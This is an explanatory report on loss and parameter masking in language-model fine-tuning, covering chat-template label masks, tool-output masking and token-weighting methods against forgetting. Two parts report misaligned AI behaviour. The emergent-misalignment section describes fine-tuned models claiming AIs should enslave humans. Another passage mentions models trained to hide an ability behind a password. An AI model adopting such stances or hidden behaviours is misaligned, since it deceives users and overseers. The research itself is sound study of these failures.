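# Masked training and masked repair in fine-tuning language models

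## What a mask does in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to give it a skill, format or manner it lacks. This changes the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Because many behaviours depend on the same weights, training for one behaviour tends to produce others too. A mask attempts to limit these side effects by switching off part of the learning signal. A loss mask excludes chosen tokens, the word-sized pieces into which a model divides text, from the score that training optimizes. A parameter mask prevents training from changing chosen weights.

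Developers can apply a mask while a model learns something new, so that it does not also learn an unwanted behavior. They can also apply one when correcting a fault in an existing model, so that the correction stays confined to the fault. The second practice has no settled name, so this report calls it "masked repair." To be useful in either case, a mask has to limit side effects better than the same run without it, better than a random mask of the same size, and preferably better than some simpler remedy.

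### From a loss to a changed weight

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, the loss on the token that did come next is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, 0.7 if it was 50%, and 2.0 if it was 14%.

The gradient of the loss has one number per weight, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent moves each weight in the opposite direction by subtracting its gradient times the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this over thousands of batches of examples.

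A loss mask enters at the loss. Give each token t a weight wₜ of 0 or 1, and write

L = −( Σ wₜ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens) ) / N

where yₜ is the token that came next and N is a count of tokens. A token with wₜ = 0 stays in the text, and the model still reads it when predicting what follows, but its own prediction earns no loss. Ordinary fine-tuning already contains such a mask. The standard loss, as Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, describe it, averages over the response tokens and leaves out both the prompt and the padding that brings the examples in a batch to equal length.

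A parameter mask enters one stage later, at the update. Give each model weight an m of 0 or 1:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × m × gradient

with the multiplication done element by element. Freezing whole layers is the same thing in large blocks. (The formula describes plain gradient descent; some optimisers can still move a weight whose m is 0.)

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is closely related to parameter masking. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, training only B and A. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, nearly 17 million weights, a LoRA of rank 8 (B has eight columns and A eight rows) leaves 65,536 numbers to train. On GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights by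 a factor of up to 10,000. The model runs on the sum W₀ + BA, and BA can alter every entry of that sum, so LoRA restricts the form of a change, which must be low-rank, much more than its location. LoRA is a very strict parameter mask only in the sense that every original weight has m = 0.

Loss masks are easy to confuse with two other kinds of mask. An attention mask controls which positions a model can read while it computes a prediction. The usual one, the causal mask, stops each position from reading later tokens. A loss mask does not change what the model can read. Masked language modelling, the method behind models such as BERT, hides words from the input and trains the model to guess them. A loss mask does nearly the reverse, since a token with wₜ = 0 stays in the input but is not a target.

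### What to divide by

The N in the masked loss looks like bookkeeping. It can spoil a comparison all the same.

Suppose a response has four tokens with losses 0.1, 0.2, 2.0 and 0.7, and the developer masks the third because it teaches something unwanted. The remaining losses sum to 1.0, so the loss is 0.33 if the developer divides by the three kept tokens and 0.25 if they divide by all four. The same divisor applies to the gradient. Without the mask, each token's gradient has a coefficient of one quarter. Dividing by the kept tokens raises that coefficient to one third, so the developer removes the masked token's contribution and also gives each remaining token a third more weight.

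The two denominators differ widely when the mask is sparse. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They kept a fifth of the response tokens, so the count of all tokens was about five times the count of kept ones. Training was stable with either denominator when they kept tokens for which the model's attention was concentrated on a few earlier positions. When they kept tokens with diffuse attention, the model learned little if they divided by all tokens, and training produced gradient spikes and erratic response lengths if they divided by the kept ones.

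The same experiments show why any comparison should include a random mask. Training on a uniformly random fifth of the tokens scored 42.60 points on held-out problems, compared with 43.55 for training on all tokens. If a random mask does this well, the fact that a carefully chosen mask preserves most of a run's benefit is very little evidence that the choice mattered. The result concerns mathematical accuracy under reinforcement learning, so it is not direct evidence about side effects.

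When examples differ in length, the way their losses are averaged also matters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example of two responses whose token losses sum to 14 over 5 tokens and 19 over 10. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives 2.35, while averaging over all 15 tokens gives 2.2. Under the first rule, each token in the short response has twice the coefficient of a token in the long one. A loss mask effectively shortens responses by unequal amounts, so under this rule, masking half of a response's tokens doubles the coefficient of each remaining token.

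Limozin and colleagues found that several popular training programs averaged the averages of small batches, in effect using the wrong N. Correcting the error in one of them raised a mean benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.1, about the size of the spread between repeated runs. An unrelated optimiser bug lowered the score by about five points. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a similar problem and avoids it by summing the losses instead of averaging them.

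Even a small effect from the choice of denominator can mislead when the effect under study is also small. In *Rethinking Length-Based Training*, Song, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 87 million weights on speech tokens and found that grouping clips of similar length in the first pass lowered its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts; lower is better) from 31.86 to 31.68. The gain disappeared when they replaced each batch's own token count with one fixed denominator. They also caution that under AdamW, a very common optimiser, the ratio of two loss coefficients is not the ratio of the resulting weight changes. This applies to the four-token example as well, where "a third harder" describes the gradient and the step may differ. The safest course for anyone testing a mask is to fix N across all runs or report results with both denominators.

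### Why neither mask isolates a behaviour

A model with two weights is enough to show the difficulty. Call them w₁ and w₂ (model weights now, not token weights), and let two behaviours have the probabilities

p(A) = sigmoid(w₁) and p(B) = sigmoid(w₁ + w₂)

where the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. Start with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so that p(A) is 0.50 and p(B) is 0.73. The developer wants more of A and no change in B, and uses both masks: B's loss has weight zero, and w₂ is frozen.

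The gradient of −log p(A) with respect to w₁ is p(A) − 1, or −0.5, so one step on A with a learning rate of 1 moves w₁ to 0.5. This raises p(A) to 0.62 and p(B) to sigmoid(1.5), or 0.82. p(B) rises because B shares w₁ with A, even though B had no loss and its private weight didn't move.

Without masks, training both weights on the sum of the two behaviours' losses would have raised p(B) to 0.88. The masks prevented less than half of that rise. Freezing w₁ instead would have stopped the spillover completely, but it would also have stopped the model from learning A, which depends only on w₁.

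*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the general form. After a small training step on one example, the log-probability of another changes by approximately the learning rate times three factors: how far the model was from the target on the trained example, how similarly the two examples depend on the weights, and a term for the model's current confidence on the other example. For the toy model this comes to 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.27, or 0.13. The true change in log p(B) is 0.11. A gap is expected, because a learning rate of 1 is far too large for the approximation to be accurate. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) extends the analysis to large language models.

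A loss mask removes some trained examples, or some tokens in them, but doesn't change the similarity between the remaining ones and everything else. A parameter mask deletes terms from the similarity, which is a sum over weights. Each term is one example's sensitivity to a weight multiplied by the other example's sensitivity to the same weight. The spillover vanishes only if the remaining terms are all zero or cancel out. In the toy model, freezing w₂ deleted a term that was already zero.

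Spillover can be a defect, but it also makes fine-tuning useful. It is how a model trained on a thousand polite answers learns to answer new questions politely. With perfect isolation, the model would learn only its training examples. The hope behind masking is that some choice of tokens or weights will allow the wanted generalisation and prevent a good part of the rest.

### Forgetting and emergent misalignment

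Forgetting, one of two side effects that recur throughout the literature, is the loss of an ability that the model had before the new training. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured it as the drop from the original score after each later stage of training, divided by the original score and averaged over the stages and tests. They trained models on five writing tasks in succession, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. The largest model, BLOOMZ-7.1B, fell from 48.8 to 33.1 on reading comprehension and from 33.1 to 25.6 on a broad knowledge test, where guessing among the four options would score about 25. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the measure than as a prediction of what a current model would lose.

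Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. The researchers who named it first reported it in 2025, and Betley, Warncke and colleagues recount and extend that work in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes asserting that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The questions were few and hand-picked, and another model graded the answers, so these percentages are not rates to expect in ordinary use. *What Shapes Emergent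 Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the misalignment varies from question to question.

In one control, the user in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching purposes, and training on the same code did not produce similar misalignment. Because the response tokens were the same in both datasets, a rule that chose which tokens to mask from the code alone could not distinguish the harmful dataset from the harmless one. The datasets differed in context, which the model still reads and, to some extent, learns from when a loss mask is applied to it.

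Training very few weights is evidently not enough to confine a behaviour either. Betley and colleagues cite work that produced emergent misalignment with a single LoRA of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. A well-placed parameter mask might still confine the behaviour.

The best-known remedy that involves no choice of tokens or weights is a KL penalty. KL divergence is a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and it is zero when the two agree. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, write the penalised loss as

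L = L_CE + λ × D_KL(θ, θ₀)

where L_CE is the ordinary next-token loss, D_KL compares the next-token probabilities of the model in training, θ, with those of the original, θ₀, and λ sets how much the difference costs. With LoRA the comparison is cheap, because switching off the added matrices brings the original model back. Kaczér and colleagues found the penalty quite effective against emergent misalignment. It did poorly, however, on a harmless arithmetic task that required the model to depart from its old habits, which is what one would expect of a penalty that charges for all change alike. A mask that cannot beat it on both counts is hard to justify.

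### Withholding a lesson and correcting one

Everything so far concerns a model that has not yet learned the unwanted behaviour. Masking keeps the model from learning the behaviour from the masked tokens, but it does not remove a behaviour the model has already learned, because masked tokens add nothing to the loss and so produce no gradient to change the weights.

Suppose that B, which has probability 0.73 in the two-weight model, is a fault. Masking B's loss leaves p(B) at 0.73 unless something else moves w₁ or w₂, and continued training on A will raise it. To lower it, the developer needs a corrective target, an example whose right answer is something other than B. The loss is then −log(1 − p(B)), and one step at learning rate 1 with both weights free lowers p(B) to 0.39, but it also lowers p(A) from 0.50 to 0.32. If the developer instead freezes w₁ and takes the step from the same starting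 point, p(A) stays at 0.50 and p(B) falls only to 0.57. This parameter mask weakens the correction per step, but it can lower p(B) without changing p(A) because B has a weight that A does not use. Whether real networks contain such weights, and whether anyone can find them, are empirical questions.

Large models respond to corrective targets. Betley and colleagues describe follow-up work in which further training on a fairly small number of benign examples notably reduced emergent misalignment, even when those examples came from a narrow task in a different domain. They also report that, in the same work, emergent misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of a mixed training set. Below that threshold, misalignment may have been absent because there were fewer bad examples, which would support withholding, or because the rest of the mixture consisted of good answers,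 which are corrective targets. The result cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experiment could, by using the same bad examples in two runs and masking the loss on the good answers in one of them.

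## Training only on the model's own turns

Most loss masks select tokens by speaker. A chat transcript contains the developer's system prompt, the user's messages, the model's replies and sometimes tool output, but the model only has to write the replies. The standard mask therefore applies the loss only to the reply tokens. It is surprisingly easy to get wrong, but it doesn't require judging which parts of a reply are harmful, so a more selective mask is worth the trouble only if it works better.

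### Building the mask

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so the developer first has to turn the conversation into one. A chat template, a small script that comes with the model, joins the messages and inserts markers where turns begin and end. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows two chat models that are built on the same base model but use different markers, so the developer should use the template for the model being trained. For training, the guide advises turning off the option that adds the opening of another assistant turn, which helps only when the model is about to reply. It also warns against adding start-of-text and end-of-text tokens a second time to text that the template has already formatted.

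The training program keeps a second list, called the labels, alongside the tokens. The list starts as a copy of the tokens, and the developer or the library replaces a label with −100 wherever the token's weight is 0. No token has the number −100, and common libraries skip that value when they compute the loss.

In one of the guide's examples, a user asks which is bigger, the moon or the sun, and the model answers "The sun." If each word, punctuation mark, line break and marker counts as one token (a real tokenizer may split some of them further), the sequence and its labels are as follows.

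| Position | Token | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens the user's turn | −100 |
| 2 | line break | −100 |
| 3–12 | the ten tokens of the question | −100 |
| 13 | end-of-turn marker | −100 |
| 14 | line break | −100 |
| 15 | marker that opens the assistant's turn | −100 |
| 16 | line break | −100 |
| 17 | The | The |
| 18 | sun | sun |
| 19 | full stop | full stop |
| 20 | end-of-turn marker | end-of-turn marker |
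| 21 | line break | −100 |

The model predicts the token at position 17 after reading the one at position 16, so the first trained prediction happens at the last token of the assistant's header, although the header itself is not a target. The library shifts the labels by one token when it computes the loss. A developer who writes the labels by hand should keep them aligned with the tokens, because shifting them again would train the model to skip a token.

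The end-of-turn marker at position 20 must stay a target because the model learns to stop by predicting it. Suppose an untrained model gives the four targets probabilities of 50%, 90%, 90% and 14%. Their losses are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, so more than two thirds of the total comes from the marker. Masking it would remove the training signal for the token this model predicts worst. The line break after the marker can be masked, since generation has ended by then.

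Positions 13 and 20 hold the same token with different labels, so a rule that masks by token number cannot produce this table. Some training code does mask that way, by setting the label of every padding token to −100. If the model has no padding token and the code pads with the end-of-text token instead, a common default, this rule also masks the end-of-text tokens that mark real endings.

Without the mask, there would be 20 predictions (the first token isn't predicted because nothing precedes it), and only four of them would be in the reply. If the loss is averaged, the mask therefore makes each reply token count five times as much.

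### Library defaults and how to check them

TRL, Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning, can build these labels automatically, but its default training targets depend on how the developer stores the data. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for version 1.12.0, TRL computes the loss only on the completions if the dataset stores prompts and completions separately, and on the whole transcript if it stores each conversation as a list of messages. Developers using the second format can limit the loss to the assistant's turns by turning on `assistant_only_loss`.

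The `assistant_only_loss` setting needs a template with a pair of markers around the assistant's text. TRL patches the templates of model families it recognises, and Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* lists Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among them. For other models, the developer has to check that the template has these markers. An answer in the forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* recommends separate prompts and completions instead, because the boundary is then explicit in the data and does not depend on a template. Older tutorials often find the reply by searching the text for a fixed string such as "### Answer:", using the `DataCollatorForCompletionOnlyLM` component described in an earlier edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. The manual for version 1.12.0 describes the two settings instead.

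Whatever the masking method, a training run with the wrong mask will usually finish without an error. You can check the mask by decoding only the tokens whose label is not −100 in a few processed examples and reading them. The mask is wrong if these tokens include text from the user or the system prompt, or if they leave out a reply's end marker. Butanium, in *Update chat tempalte to allow the use of the assistant_mask*, posted a few lines of code that print the whole chat with the kept tokens in red.

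An example may also have no tokens left to train on. By default, TRL cuts sequences to their first 1,024 tokens, so a 1,100-token prompt leaves no room for the reply. With the prompt masked, the example contributes nothing to training, although an unmasked loss would still train the model on the prompt.

### Long conversations and packed examples

For a conversation with three replies, the developer can put loss on all three in one sequence, or make three examples that each end in a different reply and mask the loss on everything before it. Because of the causal mask, the model makes the same predictions from the same context with either method. If the developer sums the token losses, the two methods also give the same gradient. The single sequence takes less computation.

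This equivalence fails if the template changes old replies. Some templates for reasoning models drop the reasoning from earlier turns, so showing every reply as the model would have written it requires separate examples. The *chat parser* in rLLM, a library for training agents, has a function that builds such an example for the final reply. It splits the conversation at the last assistant message and encodes everything earlier as the prompt, with the option to accumulate reasoning turned off. An earlier reply may also be a mistake that the user later corrects. Such a reply belongs in the context, but a mask that selects only by speaker would train the model to repeat it.

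Packing joins several short examples into one sequence of fixed length, so that less computation goes to padding. Each label moves with its token, so the loss mask survives, but the second reply can still draw on the first conversation unless something blocks attention at the boundary. TRL's default packing strategy turns on a padding-free mode designed for FlashAttention, an attention program that can process several sequences laid end to end. The library also offers a "wrapped" strategy that cuts an example wherever the sequence fills up. The second half of a reply can then start a new sequence with its loss still on, which trains the model to produce that text without a prompt. The default strategy truncates examples that are too long, so they lose their ending, including the end-of-turn marker.

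### Tool and search outputs

An agent's transcript alternates between calls the model writes, such as a search query, and results the tool returns. The calls need loss because they are response tokens, while the results are context. In supervised fine-tuning, loss on the results would train the model to continue past its own query and invent the search results. The end marker after each call also needs loss, because the model must learn to stop there and let the real tool run.

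In reinforcement learning, the objective itself gives a reason for the mask. The model produces actions aᵢ, the tools return observations oᵢ, and the whole episode earns a reward R. The probability of the episode is

p(episode) = Π π(aᵢ | history) × Π P(oᵢ | history, aᵢ)

where π is the model and P describes the tools. Training needs the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the model's weights. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the sum for the tools has a gradient of zero, because changing the model's weights does not change what a search engine returns for a given query. What remains is the average over episodes of

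R × Σ ∇ log π(aᵢ | history)

which contains the model's own tokens only. Giving the retrieved tokens a weight of 1 would add terms that do not belong to this gradient. After a rewarded episode they would train the model to predict the text of the pages it retrieved, and after a penalised one they would push it away from that text, whatever the quality of the search. Since a few retrieved pages can easily be longer than everything the model wrote, these terms could outweigh the real ones.

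### Testimony for masking prompts

No such derivation exists for ordinary chat data. Loss on the user's messages is a legitimate training objective, and whether it does harm depends on what else it changes.

Much of the case against training on whole transcripts is testimony. One researcher who supervises empirical alignment projects says it is by far the most common mistake he sees, present in almost every project. He recalls a customer-service model that made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment during a demonstration to a potential customer; its developer eventually found that a user had said it in the training data. His concern is mainly with research, though, and he would be mildly surprised if the practice often caused odd behaviour in commercial products. One objection he has heard is that training on a related side task often helps, which is the idea behind pretraining.

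Another practitioner, who deliberately trained models to have hidden behaviours, such as showing an ability only after a password, found it easier to instil the behaviour without disturbing baseline capabilities when the loss covered only the assistant's text. The difference seemed largest when system prompts were long. The practitioner gave two explanations. A LoRA has limited capacity, and irrelevant tokens may take up some of it. Also, the same system prompt often recurs in every transcript, so training on it resembles many passes over one repeated text.

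Both explanations are plausible and testable. If LoRA capacity is the cause, the advantage of masking should shrink as the rank increases. If repetition is the cause, the advantage should shrink when every transcript has a different prompt. The account includes no numbers and no controlled comparison.

### Fractional prompt weights

The weight on a prompt token can also be between 0 and 1. OpenAI used to let users of its fine-tuning service set a `prompt_loss_weight`, which defaulted to 0.01, and said that a little prompt loss could stabilise training when completions were short. It withdrew the option in January 2024. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea on two older 7-billion-parameter models from Meta, LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2. They trained each on three datasets with ten prompt weights from 0 to 1, for a total of 60 runs, and scored every resulting model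 on 13 general benchmarks.

Prompt weight had no significant relationship with performance on the two datasets where completions were longer than prompts, though the statistical model also fitted these data poorly. On the third, where completions averaged 8% of the length of prompts, performance rose and then fell as the weight increased, and the fitted curve peaked at a weight of 0.24. Full masking was almost always the worst setting on the benchmarks that showed a clear trend. Changing the weight improved scores by less than two percentage points on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, but by about twenty points on the two long-answer tests, where the best weight was close to 1.

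The token counts partly explain the pattern. In the short-completion dataset, an average example had 179 prompt tokens and 15 completion tokens. With no mask, the completion carries about 8% of the total weight in the loss. At the fitted optimum, a prompt weight of 0.24, it still carries only about 25%. At OpenAI's old default of 0.01, it carries 89%, which is close to full masking. In the dataset with the longest completions, the completion already carries 89% of the weight with no mask, so changing the prompt weight can't make much difference.

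The gains don't seem to come from greater stability, since Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that small prompt weights made the training loss more erratic. Weights up to about 0.1 also left the model closer to its starting point than full masking did, and they regard prompt loss as a form of regularisation, which restrains how far training changes a model. That would favour prompt loss as a way to limit side effects, contrary to the practitioner's report. But the fitted optimum of 0.24 lies above the range in which the model stayed close, so closeness cannot be the whole explanation. The result also doesn't directly contradict the practitioner's report, because the training recipe they reused updates all of the model's weights, which leaves no small LoRA to fill up, and its prompts vary from example to example.

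Using a fractional weight today may require writing some code, because the −100 convention only switches a token's loss on or off. TRL's trainer accepts a custom loss function, though.

### Masked and unmasked runs on particular tasks

Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025) also got slightly better results without masking in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic school mathematics problems in nine languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Swahili, with and without loss on the problem text. They summed the token losses, so the mask did not change the weight of the response tokens. Average accuracy over seven test languages was 39.4% without the mask and 38.7% with it. With 250 questions per language, the gap amounts to 12 answers out of 1,750, which is too few to support a general rule.

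The results differed by language. The unmasked model scored 25.6% in Yoruba against 19.6% for the masked one, and it also did better in Swahili and Zulu. Ogundepo and colleagues suggest that loss on the problems helps a model learn a language it barely knows, which makes sense if the prompts are some of the little Yoruba it is ever trained on. In English and French, neither of which was in the training data, the masked model was ahead by 3.6 and 1.6 points. This is consistent with masking confining the change a little better. However, both models improved on the original in both languages, so they differed only in how much they gained.

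In *Repairs in a Block World*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024) studied a case in which part of the assistant's own text is wrong. A person tells a robot to move a block, the robot points at the wrong one, and the person corrects it. The "repairs" of the title are these corrections, not masked repair. The researchers fine-tuned two vision-language models, Idefics2 and LLaVA, in three ways: with loss on everything, on everything except the robot's wrong guess, and on the final answer alone.

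When the loss covered only the final answer, accuracy in choosing the block after a correction rose from 26% to 47% for Idefics2 and from 44% to 54% for LLaVA. Masking only the wrong guess raised Idefics2's accuracy to just 32% and lowered LLaVA's to 37%. This suggests that most of the benefit came from excluding the user's turns from the loss. On the harder task of deciding where to put the block, masking the user's turns seems to have hurt performance. LLaVA's average error after a correction grew from 3.7 to 4.6 block widths. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues think that the extra prompt tokens help a model learn a difficult task, especially when training data are scarce.

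The newest of these comparisons concerns copying, an unwanted habit. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA to play film characters, giving it a short biography of each. They computed the loss on the whole sequence, including the biographies, for one version, and only on the character's final turn for the other, masked version. A second model then read the dialogue and chose which of three biographies belonged to the character. Its accuracy was the same or slightly lower with the masked version, depending on what else it was shown, and the largest drop was from 71% to 67%.

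Occhipinti and colleagues counted a rare word as copied if it appeared in both a biography and a speaker's turns. Out of 4,375 dialogues, the mask reduced the number in which characters reused words from their own biography from 129 to 116, and the number in which the other speaker used words from the character's biography from 115 to 83. But the number in which characters used words from the other speaker's biography rose from 59 to 74. The researchers chose the mask for their main experiments on this evidence, which comes from a single random seed. Fine-tuning with or without the mask reduced the share of dialogues in which characters reused rare words from their own biography from 42% to about 3%. This was already below the 5.8% in the human-written dialogues, so there was little copying left for the mask to prevent.

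These studies provide little evidence about side effects. Only Huerta-Enochian and Ko scored their models on a broad set of tasks outside the training data, and their regression compares prompt weights with one another, so it does not show how much ability the original model lost. The African-languages study provides limited evidence from mathematics in English and French. The block-world and film-character comparisons tested only the trained task. A masked run also trains on fewer tokens, so a control that masks tokens at random would be needed to show whether the choice of tokens matters.

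### Choosing between them

Masking everything but the model's replies is the right choice for reinforcement learning with tools. It is also a sound default for supervised fine-tuning when replies are long, because including the prompt loss then makes little difference. The case for masking is strongest when system prompts are long and repetitive, when users' messages contain things the model should never say, or when an experiment is meant to show the effect of training on certain replies. In such an experiment, loss on the prompts would introduce a second possible cause of the results. If the transcripts contain wrong replies that users correct, the mask should cover the wrong replies too.

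The main reason to try something other than full masking is that the training data has short replies to varied prompts. A classifier trained to answer in one word, for example, gets only two or three target tokens per example under full masking. In such cases it is worth comparing full masking with a few prompt weights between 0.01 and 0.5, on tests of both the skill and unrelated abilities. Full loss on the prompts makes most sense when the prompts themselves are worth learning, as with a language or specialised notation that the model hardly knows. The developer should then expect the model to also get better at writing such prompts, and should still mask the tool outputs.

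## Selecting response tokens to limit forgetting

A mask that selects tokens by speaker treats every token of a reply alike. Training on some of those tokens may make the model forget more of its existing abilities than training on others, and since 2025 several groups have proposed masking or down-weighting the tokens that cause more forgetting. Their rules use only the probabilities a model assigns, so nobody has to read and judge the data. But the rules differ in which tokens they mask or down-weight, and lowering the learning rate achieves much of the same result.

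### Why unlikely tokens might cost more

A model gives each candidate token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, where p is the target's probability. Its magnitude is therefore 0.98 for a target with probability 0.02, about twenty times the 0.05 for a target with probability 0.95. In the approximation given earlier, the change in an unrelated behaviour is proportional to the model's distance from the target, so unlikely targets should cause most of that change.

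Usually only a few tokens in a response are hard for the model to predict, so a small part of the response can supply most of its gradient. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models already predict most tokens in specialised training data with high confidence, even when they do badly on the overall task. The other tokens were hard mainly because of missing domain knowledge or a difference in style.

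An unlikely token may be what the developer wants to teach. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the model may be uncertain and the target informative, or the model may confidently prefer a sound alternative and the target may be noise. Ordinary fine-tuning corrects the model strongly in both cases. Most proposed remedies put a weight of zero or more on each token's loss, which can weaken the push towards a target but can't reverse it.

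### Using the target's probability

The simplest rule masks every target whose perplexity is too high. For a single token, perplexity is 1/p. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, run the original model over the training data once, before training, and set

wₜ = 0 if 1/pₜ > 2.5, otherwise wₜ = 1

The rule masks every target token with a probability below 0.4, which is 20 to 24% of the tokens in the data. It came from the observation that models forget less when they train on answers they generated themselves. Llama 3 8B's own answers to a set of Python exercises had a mean perplexity of 1.16, compared with 4.83 for the human-written answers. Generating and filtering such answers took at least 12 hours of GPU time per run, while computing the mask took a few minutes.

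Wu and colleagues trained models with LoRA on either the Python exercises or competition mathematics. They measured forgetting as the average relative change on the other tests, which covered mathematics, code and science questions. After standard training on mathematics, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 17.8% lower on mathematics and 14.1% lower on the other tests. With the mask, it scored 6.4% higher on mathematics and 0.3% lower on the other tests. For Gemma 2 2B, the mask changed a 22.8% loss on mathematics to a 7.8% gain and cut forgetting from 36.7% to 2.9%.

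The programming results are less impressive. Gemma with the mask gained 0.0% on the exercises and 0.4% on the other tests, so it performed about as well as it would have without training. Standard training lowered performance on the target task in all four combinations of model and dataset, so developers would discard these baseline runs.

Wu and colleagues included a random-mask control for Gemma on the Python exercises. Without a mask, the model lost 38.2% on the other tests. Masking a random quarter of the tokens reduced this drop to 8.6%, about three quarters of the improvement that the perplexity mask achieved. Masking the quarter with the *lowest* perplexity did just as well, at 7.9%. This is hard to explain if unlikely tokens cause the forgetting, because the easiest tokens have almost no gradient and removing them should have changed very little. It seems more likely that the unmasked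 baseline was fragile and almost any change would have improved it.

Still, the choice of tokens had some effect. Gemma's score on the exercises fell by 15.6% with the random mask and did not fall with the perplexity mask. Masking only the 6% of tokens with a perplexity above 1,000 reduced forgetting to 2.9%. When a larger Gemma model computed the perplexities, the smaller model's score fell by 3.8%, whereas it rose slightly with the smaller model's own mask. This would be expected if the harm depends on which tokens the trained model itself assigns low probability.

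Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting, or TALR, is a softer rule from Lin and colleagues' paper. It chooses weights that sum to one and minimise

Σ wₜ ℓₜ + τ Σ wₜ log wₜ

where ℓₜ is the token's loss. The first term favours easy tokens, and the second stops the weights from collapsing onto a handful of them. The solution is

wₜ ∝ exp(−ℓₜ / τ)

with τ set to the median token loss in the batch. A token with the median loss gets a factor of 0.37, and a token with three times that loss gets 0.05. Because TALR recomputes the weights during training, a hard token gains weight as the model comes to predict it. Lin and colleagues compare this to a curriculum that starts with easy material.

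### Using the model's uncertainty

Neither rule distinguishes a model that has no idea what comes next from one that is sure of something else. Entropy can. It is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

summed over the candidate tokens v, and it measures how widely the model spreads its probability. It is zero when the model is certain and 3.0 when twenty tokens are equally likely.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, attribute most forgetting to "confident conflicts", targets with low probability at positions where the model has low entropy. In a pilot experiment they masked the tokens that ranked in the bottom 15% on both measures, and forgetting nearly disappeared. Their full method, EAFT, replaces the mask with a weight

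wₜ = Hₜ / ln 20

and computes the entropy over the twenty likeliest tokens. The target's own probability does not enter the formula. EAFT therefore also gives low weight to tokens that the model confidently gets right, but these had hardly any gradient to lose.

Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 mathematics problems with answers written by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The general score below is the mean score on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and Chinese pronoun resolution.

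| Model | Maths before | Maths, standard | Maths, EAFT | General before | General, standard | General, EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |

EAFT kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and prevented between a third and four fifths of the forgetting. The 32B result is the most persuasive because that model improved substantially. The smallest model gained only about a point from either method, and most of its forgetting was on the Chinese pronoun test. On medical questions and tool use, EAFT again scored within a point of standard training on the target task and caused less forgetting.

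Diao and colleagues did not compare EAFT with a random mask. They did try a hard mask on the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, which prevented forgetting but cut the mathematics score to 65.6, below the untrained model's 68.3. They conclude that confident conflicts carry information the model needs. However, the mask also covered low-entropy tokens that the model had right, and a model that only missed some information in training should have stayed near its starting score.

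The paper also compares EAFT with TALR, which did no better than standard training on two of the three models. But the paper describes TALR as concentrating on hard tokens, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues propose. If the implementation followed that description, the comparison did not test TALR.

EKSFT, from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, masks the tokens that EAFT favours. Its purpose is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and training reinforces the successful attempts. If all the attempts are alike, there is little to choose between. At each step EKSFT does the following:

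1. Compute the entropy at every response token, and the KL divergence of the current model's probabilities from those of the original model.
2. Mask the fifth of the tokens with the highest entropy and the fifth with the highest divergence.
3. Apply the ordinary loss to the remaining tokens.
4. On the masked tokens, subtract 0.05 times the mean entropy from the loss and add 0.05 times the mean divergence.

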